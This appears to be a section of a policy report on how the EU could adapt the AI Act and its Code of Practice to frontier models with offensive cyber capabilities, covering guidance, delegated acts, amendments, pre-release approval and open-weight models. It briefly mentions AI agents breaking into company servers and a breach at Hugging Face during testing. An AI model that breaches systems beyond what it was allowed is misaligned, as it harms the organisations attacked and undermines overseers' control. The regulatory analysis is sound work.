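The European Commission acknowledges in its plan that AI finds flaws faster than it helps to fix them, which favours attackers. In response, it planned a competition to develop AI tools for repairing software and a pilot scheme to match critical open-source projects with sponsors. A power company might, for example, lend engineers to a project whose code it uses. The scheme addresses the right problem, but it is voluntary. The CRA will add some pressure from December 2027, when manufacturers must handle flaws in their products, including those in open-source components. Open-source stewards, the organisations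 that support such projects over the long term, must start reporting exploited flaws on the same date. Manufacturers could ease the maintainers' workload by contributing tested fixes, but would add to it if they only forwarded more AI-generated reports.

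## Deciding whether a new capability requires new rules

The hacking ability that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 did not need a new legal definition, because the Code of Practice already listed automated vulnerability discovery as an example of cyber offence and Recital 110 of the AI Act also mentions it. At the time, however, the EU could not yet enforce the rules and had no way to test Anthropic's model itself.

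A future capability may fit the rules less well. The EU could respond in several ways, and the quicker ones generally change less. Most of the timeframes below are estimates.

| Response | Who decides | Likely time | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | AI Office | Weeks to months | How the Office expects providers to apply the Act and the Code | Anyone's legal duties |
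| Revised guidelines | Commission | Months | The Commission's reading of terms such as "provider" | The text of the Act |
| Update of the Code | Drafters and the AI Office; each signatory then decides whether to accept | 6 to 12 months | Signatories' tests, tiers and deadlines | The duties of non-signatories |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 6 to 12 months | The compute threshold, designation criteria and documentation annexes | Article 55, the exclusions and the fines |
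| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Years | Technical ways to meet a duty | The duty itself |
| Article 112 review | Commission | Reports due in 2028, 2029 and 2031 | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a proposal | The law |
| Amendment | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | 8 months to over 3 years | Any part of the Act | How well the EU can enforce it abroad |

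### Guidance and guidelines

The AI Office can publish guidance without anyone's approval. In October 2026, for example, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret the Code's commitment on responsibility for systemic risk within a company. The report added recommendations but did not change the Code's text.

Guidance can have more effect than its legal status suggests, because Article 55 and the Code both require tests that reflect the state of the art. If the AI Office advised signatories to allow at least 100 million tokens per attempt on a cyber range, a company that allowed only 2.5 million would struggle to defend its tests as state of the art.

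The Commission could also revise its 2025 guidelines, for instance to say that anyone who fine-tunes a model to write attack code becomes the provider of a new model, however little compute they use. But it cannot use guidelines to remove the exclusion for testing before release.

### Updating the Code

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates reviews of the Code "as appropriate". The article sets no date for a review.

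The independent experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter asked the Commission for a firmer process, in a statement that Zacherl reproduces. They wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, so that providers could plan for them. The first would fall in July 2027 on that schedule. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments.

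The first version of the chapter took nine months to draft, and the chairs thought a review could be less thorough. It could add a common cyber tier, or require signatories to deliver the Model Report some weeks before release instead of on the day of release.

Emergency updates are harder to reconcile with a voluntary code. If an update took effect immediately, signatories would be bound by terms they had never agreed to, and they could respond by withdrawing. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking companies to accept an emergency procedure in advance, one that applies only in narrowly defined circumstances and sets an end date for each update.

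If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, Article 56 also allows the Commission to set common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act. These rules could also apply to non-signatories such as Meta. The Commission found the Code adequate in August 2025, so it would first have to explain what had changed. The Omnibus altered the Commission's powers over codes, so anyone relying on this power should check the current text.

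### Delegated acts

A delegated act lets the Commission change limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. They can block the act but not rewrite it, and either can revoke the Commission's delegated power.

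If the Commission adopted a delegated act on 1 February 2027, it could normally enter into force after 1 May, or after 1 August if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period. It could take effect sooner if both said early that they would not object. Drafting and consultation before adoption take additional time.

Three of these powers matter for cyber risk:

- **The compute threshold and benchmarks, Article 51(3).** The Commission must update these when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission has said that it could adjust the threshold or introduce additional ones.
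- **The designation criteria, Article 52(4).** The Commission can specify and update the list in Annex XIII.
- **The documentation annexes, Article 53(5) and (6).** The Commission can set methods for measuring what providers document, and amend the lists of required information.

The chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 floating-point operations within a few years, although they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude many of these models, including the 400-billion-parameter example at 3.6 × 10^25. It would still not cover the 40-billion-parameter model that was unusually good at hacking, because that model is below both thresholds.

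A benchmark would address the second problem better. The Commission could add success on a hard cyber range as an indicator of high-impact capabilities and raise the compute threshold at the same time. The AI Office could then concentrate on fewer models without overlooking a small, dangerous one. The benchmark would need to be replaced regularly, since the best models quickly saturate a fixed test.

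The designation criteria can also understate the reach of models that anyone can download. They measure reach partly by counting registered users, but people who download a model's weights need not register with its developer. Adding downloads to the criteria would be a simple improvement.

A change to the documentation annexes would bind every provider of a covered model, including those that have not signed the Code. The Commission could, for example, require providers to record the computing budget of each cyber test. The AI Office would still have to ask for the record, because the annexes set no reporting deadline.

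### Standards and scheduled reviews

A harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not, but it is a poor response to a sudden new ability because standards can arrive late. The European Commission cited such delays as a reason to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. A standard for cyber tests could also be out of date by the time it appeared, unless it described how to choose a test instead of prescribing one.

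Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act at fixed times. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, which gives the article as originally adopted, the main dates are:

- **2 August 2028:** whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources, and how to improve supervision
- **2 August 2029:** the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it
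- **2 August 2031:** how enforcement has worked

The Commission also reviews the prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses every year, but this review does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission does not have to wait for any of these dates, because Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments if necessary in light of technological developments.

### How long the Omnibus took

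The 2026 Omnibus shows how quickly the EU can amend the Act when the institutions want to.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus | 0 |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement | 169 |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the text | 209 |
| By 29 June | The Council approves it | 222 |
| 8 July | Date of the regulation | 231 |
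| 27 July | It enters into force | 250 |

The institutions had a strong reason to pass the Omnibus quickly, because the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported when the Commission made its proposal. The Omnibus postponed those rules six days before they were due to apply. Lawmakers would have no such deadline for adding new duties for model providers, and would probably face more opposition. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

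Even in 250 days, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than triple if it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026.

The Omnibus also shows that lawmakers can respond to a new harm by adding to a bill already under negotiation. The final text bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Your AI Reference reports that the ban would apply from 2 December 2026. The Commission's summary of its original proposal does not list this ban, so lawmakers probably added it during negotiations. Lawmakers who want a new cyber duty quickly could therefore look for a suitable bill already under negotiation.

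### A test for new capabilities

Four questions help to show which response is appropriate:

1. **Is the capability within the Code's definition of cyber offence?** If so, signatories must already assess it. If not, they may still have to, because Commitment 2 requires them to look for systemic risks through a structured process. A capability that falls outside both points to an update of the Code.
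2. **Do existing tiers and evaluations detect it?** If the definition is adequate but the tests miss the ability, the AI Office needs better tests, guidance or a common tier. New legislation would be too slow and probably unnecessary.
3. **Can current powers reach the provider?** If the obstacle is a disputed interpretation, new guidelines may help. If it is the text of the Act, only an amendment or a court ruling can settle the matter.
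4. **Does the harm come from a model or actor outside the rules?** If so, stricter duties for companies that already comply would achieve little. The EU would need to act through other laws, cooperate with other governments, or help the likely victims defend themselves.

The answers for automated vulnerability discovery differ:

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Within the definition? | Yes, expressly | No new definition |
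| Detected by tiers and tests? | Mostly. AISI's tests and work on real software revealed the ability, but no test measured an attack on many targets, and companies define their tiers differently | Better tests and a common cyber tier |
| Can the Commission reach the provider? | Yes since August 2026, if the model is on the EU market. Its power over a model still under test is disputed | Possibly an amendment to the testing exclusion |
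| Outside the rules? | Partly. Other developers may release similar models without safeguards, and software makers and hospitals have to fix the flaws | Measures on downloadable models, and faster repairs |

Given these answers, the April disclosure justified better testing and enforcement more than a new set of rules for models. It also revealed a gap in other laws, which do not clearly require a provider whose model finds thousands of flaws to tell EU authorities about them.

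The test gives a different result for an agent that breaks into a company's servers without causing lasting harm. The Code requires signatories to report a serious breach of this kind within five days, but the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover it. Neither issuing guidance nor updating the Code can extend that definition, so this case is a better argument for amending the Act.

### Is enforcement enough?

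The June 2026 CEPS commentary argues that the legal text "mostly already covers" the problem, and that the EU needs an AI Office that can evaluate offensive cyber abilities itself rather than rely on developers' attestations. The events of 2026 largely support this. AISI tested Mythos Preview without any power under the AI Act, while ENISA had to negotiate for access to a version of Mythos. A new duty would not have given the EU a cyber range or the people to run it.

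Several organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, make a similar case in an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the Commission to use all its existing powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about compute and test results.

Better enforcement would not fix some weaknesses in the Act's text. Article 93 does not clearly let the Commission order a provider to redo a poor cyber test, and the legal basis for interim measures is doubtful. CEPS is therefore more convincing about which capabilities the Act covers than about whether the Commission has all the powers it needs.

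The Commission's science and ethics advisers take a position between these views. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends that the EU avoid weakening existing law and adapt regulation as the technology changes. It also calls for evaluation capacity independent of developers and stronger testing of uses that are hard to reverse.

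### Approval before release

*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) argues that a future revision of the AI Act should require authorisation before a model with systemic risk reaches the market. EU law usually does not let companies decide for themselves whether to put medicines, aircraft or chemicals on the market. The Act requires an assessment before high-risk systems such as recruitment software are released, but it does not require an equivalent check by an authority for the most capable models.

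Farrell also points out that one company's caution does not bind its competitors. Within days of Anthropic deciding to restrict Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced it would release a similarly capable model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, with far looser restrictions.

Requiring approval before release would also cause problems. The AI Office would need staff, tests and a standard for acceptable risk, which the Code currently leaves to signatories. OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra about 75 days after GPT‑6 Astra, so if each approval had taken three months, the newer model would have been ready before the older one was approved. Security teams would also have to wait for tools that help them fix flaws. Approval at release would not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

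These objections are weaker when a release is irreversible, so approval is easiest to justify for the most capable downloadable models.

A waiting period would be less burdensome than requiring approval for every model, and would still give the AI Office time to read the evidence. The rules could require providers to submit the full Model Report 20 business days before release, and let them proceed unless the Commission objected. Signatories could adopt the earlier deadline by updating the Code, but giving the Commission a formal right to object would require amending the AI Act.

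In a smaller step in this direction, the Commission plans to develop criteria by 2027 for independent evaluators who test models before deployment, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. ICTbusiness' *EC Presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI* states that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market. That is correct, but the provider is responsible for the evaluation, which does not constitute official approval.

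### The case for lighter duties

Others think the EU already regulates AI too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave the EU more time. Her criticism is about high-risk systems, so it does not show that Article 55's duties are excessive. Industry groups have objected more specifically to the model rules. CCIA Europe, for example, wanted narrower powers to inspect models and no interim measures.

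The best argument for lighter model duties is that the EU acts largely alone. If its rules add compliance costs that developers don't face elsewhere, they may release their models later in Europe or not at all, and European defenders would lose access to the best tools. This risk is real, but the delay over Mythos is weak evidence for it, because that delay came from unfinished negotiations and a US export order. There is no public sign that EU duties caused it.

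Supporters of lighter duties and supporters of stronger oversight could both back a higher compute threshold, which the chairs suggested the Commission might adopt. Companies with models well behind the best would have less to do, and the AI Office would have more time for the models most likely to enable large-scale attacks.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation duties, but the exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. Its provider then has the same duties as any other provider of a model with systemic risk.

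Enforcing the rules is difficult. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, according to CEPS. Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights from sites such as Hugging Face. The Commission can fine a foreign developer, but it may struggle to collect the fine if the company has no assets in the EU.

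Open-weight models may also catch up quickly. CEPS describes a pessimistic scenario in which one matches Mythos within 18 months, or by December 2027. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard. That leaderboard ranks models mainly by which answers users prefer, so it is weak evidence of hacking ability. AISI's earlier estimate of a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks is more relevant. If the Commission proposed an amendment on 1 January 2027 and it took as long as the Omnibus, it would take effect on 8 September, perhaps after an open-weight model had matched Mythos.

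CEPS proposes duties for platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with its view that the EU does not need a new law, because Article 93 orders apply to a model's provider, not to a website that hosts a copy. A modest version might require platforms to check that a developer has notified the Commission before they host a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Platforms might also have to remove the official copy if the Commission orders a withdrawal.

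Platform duties would slow casual users down, but a ransomware group could still get the file from a mirror site or a file-sharing network.

A general ban would also have a drawback. Open-weight models let a European bank or ministry run AI on its own computers, where a foreign government cannot switch it off. The United States in effect switched off Mythos 5 in June. The EU can do the most before a dangerous model is uploaded, when it can examine the developer's assessment and, if necessary, restrict the release. If the developer ignores the EU, fixing software flaws faster is the more dependable protection.

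### What the Commission has decided since May 2026

As of 6 December 2026, there appears to be no public decision to revise the Code, the compute threshold or the designation criteria. The Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25. The Commission also does not appear to have proposed new duties for model providers in response to Mythos or the agent breaches.

The Commission's main response was its cybersecurity plan of 7 July. The Record reports that Virkkunen said no new legislation would accompany the plan, because the Commission wanted to focus on enforcing existing rules. Under the plan, the Commission and ENISA are to draft a blueprint for access to advanced models for cybersecurity by the end of 2026. The blueprint could make access fairer and more predictable, but it could not require a developer to grant access unless the law changed.

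On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026) lists a meeting with the leading developers and further work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning, but no amendment to the AI Act.

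Later that month, the New York Times found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). They were weighing the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, publicly criticised the Commission for failing to keep pace.

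In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, the European Commission names "rogue artificial intelligence agents" among the threats facing the EU, but it also promises to look for ways to simplify digital rules. In a Commission progress report published the same day, Virkkunen said she intended to continue a "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law. If this leads to another bill amending the AI Act, lawmakers could use it to close the gaps on testing and incident reports, or to reduce model providers' duties.
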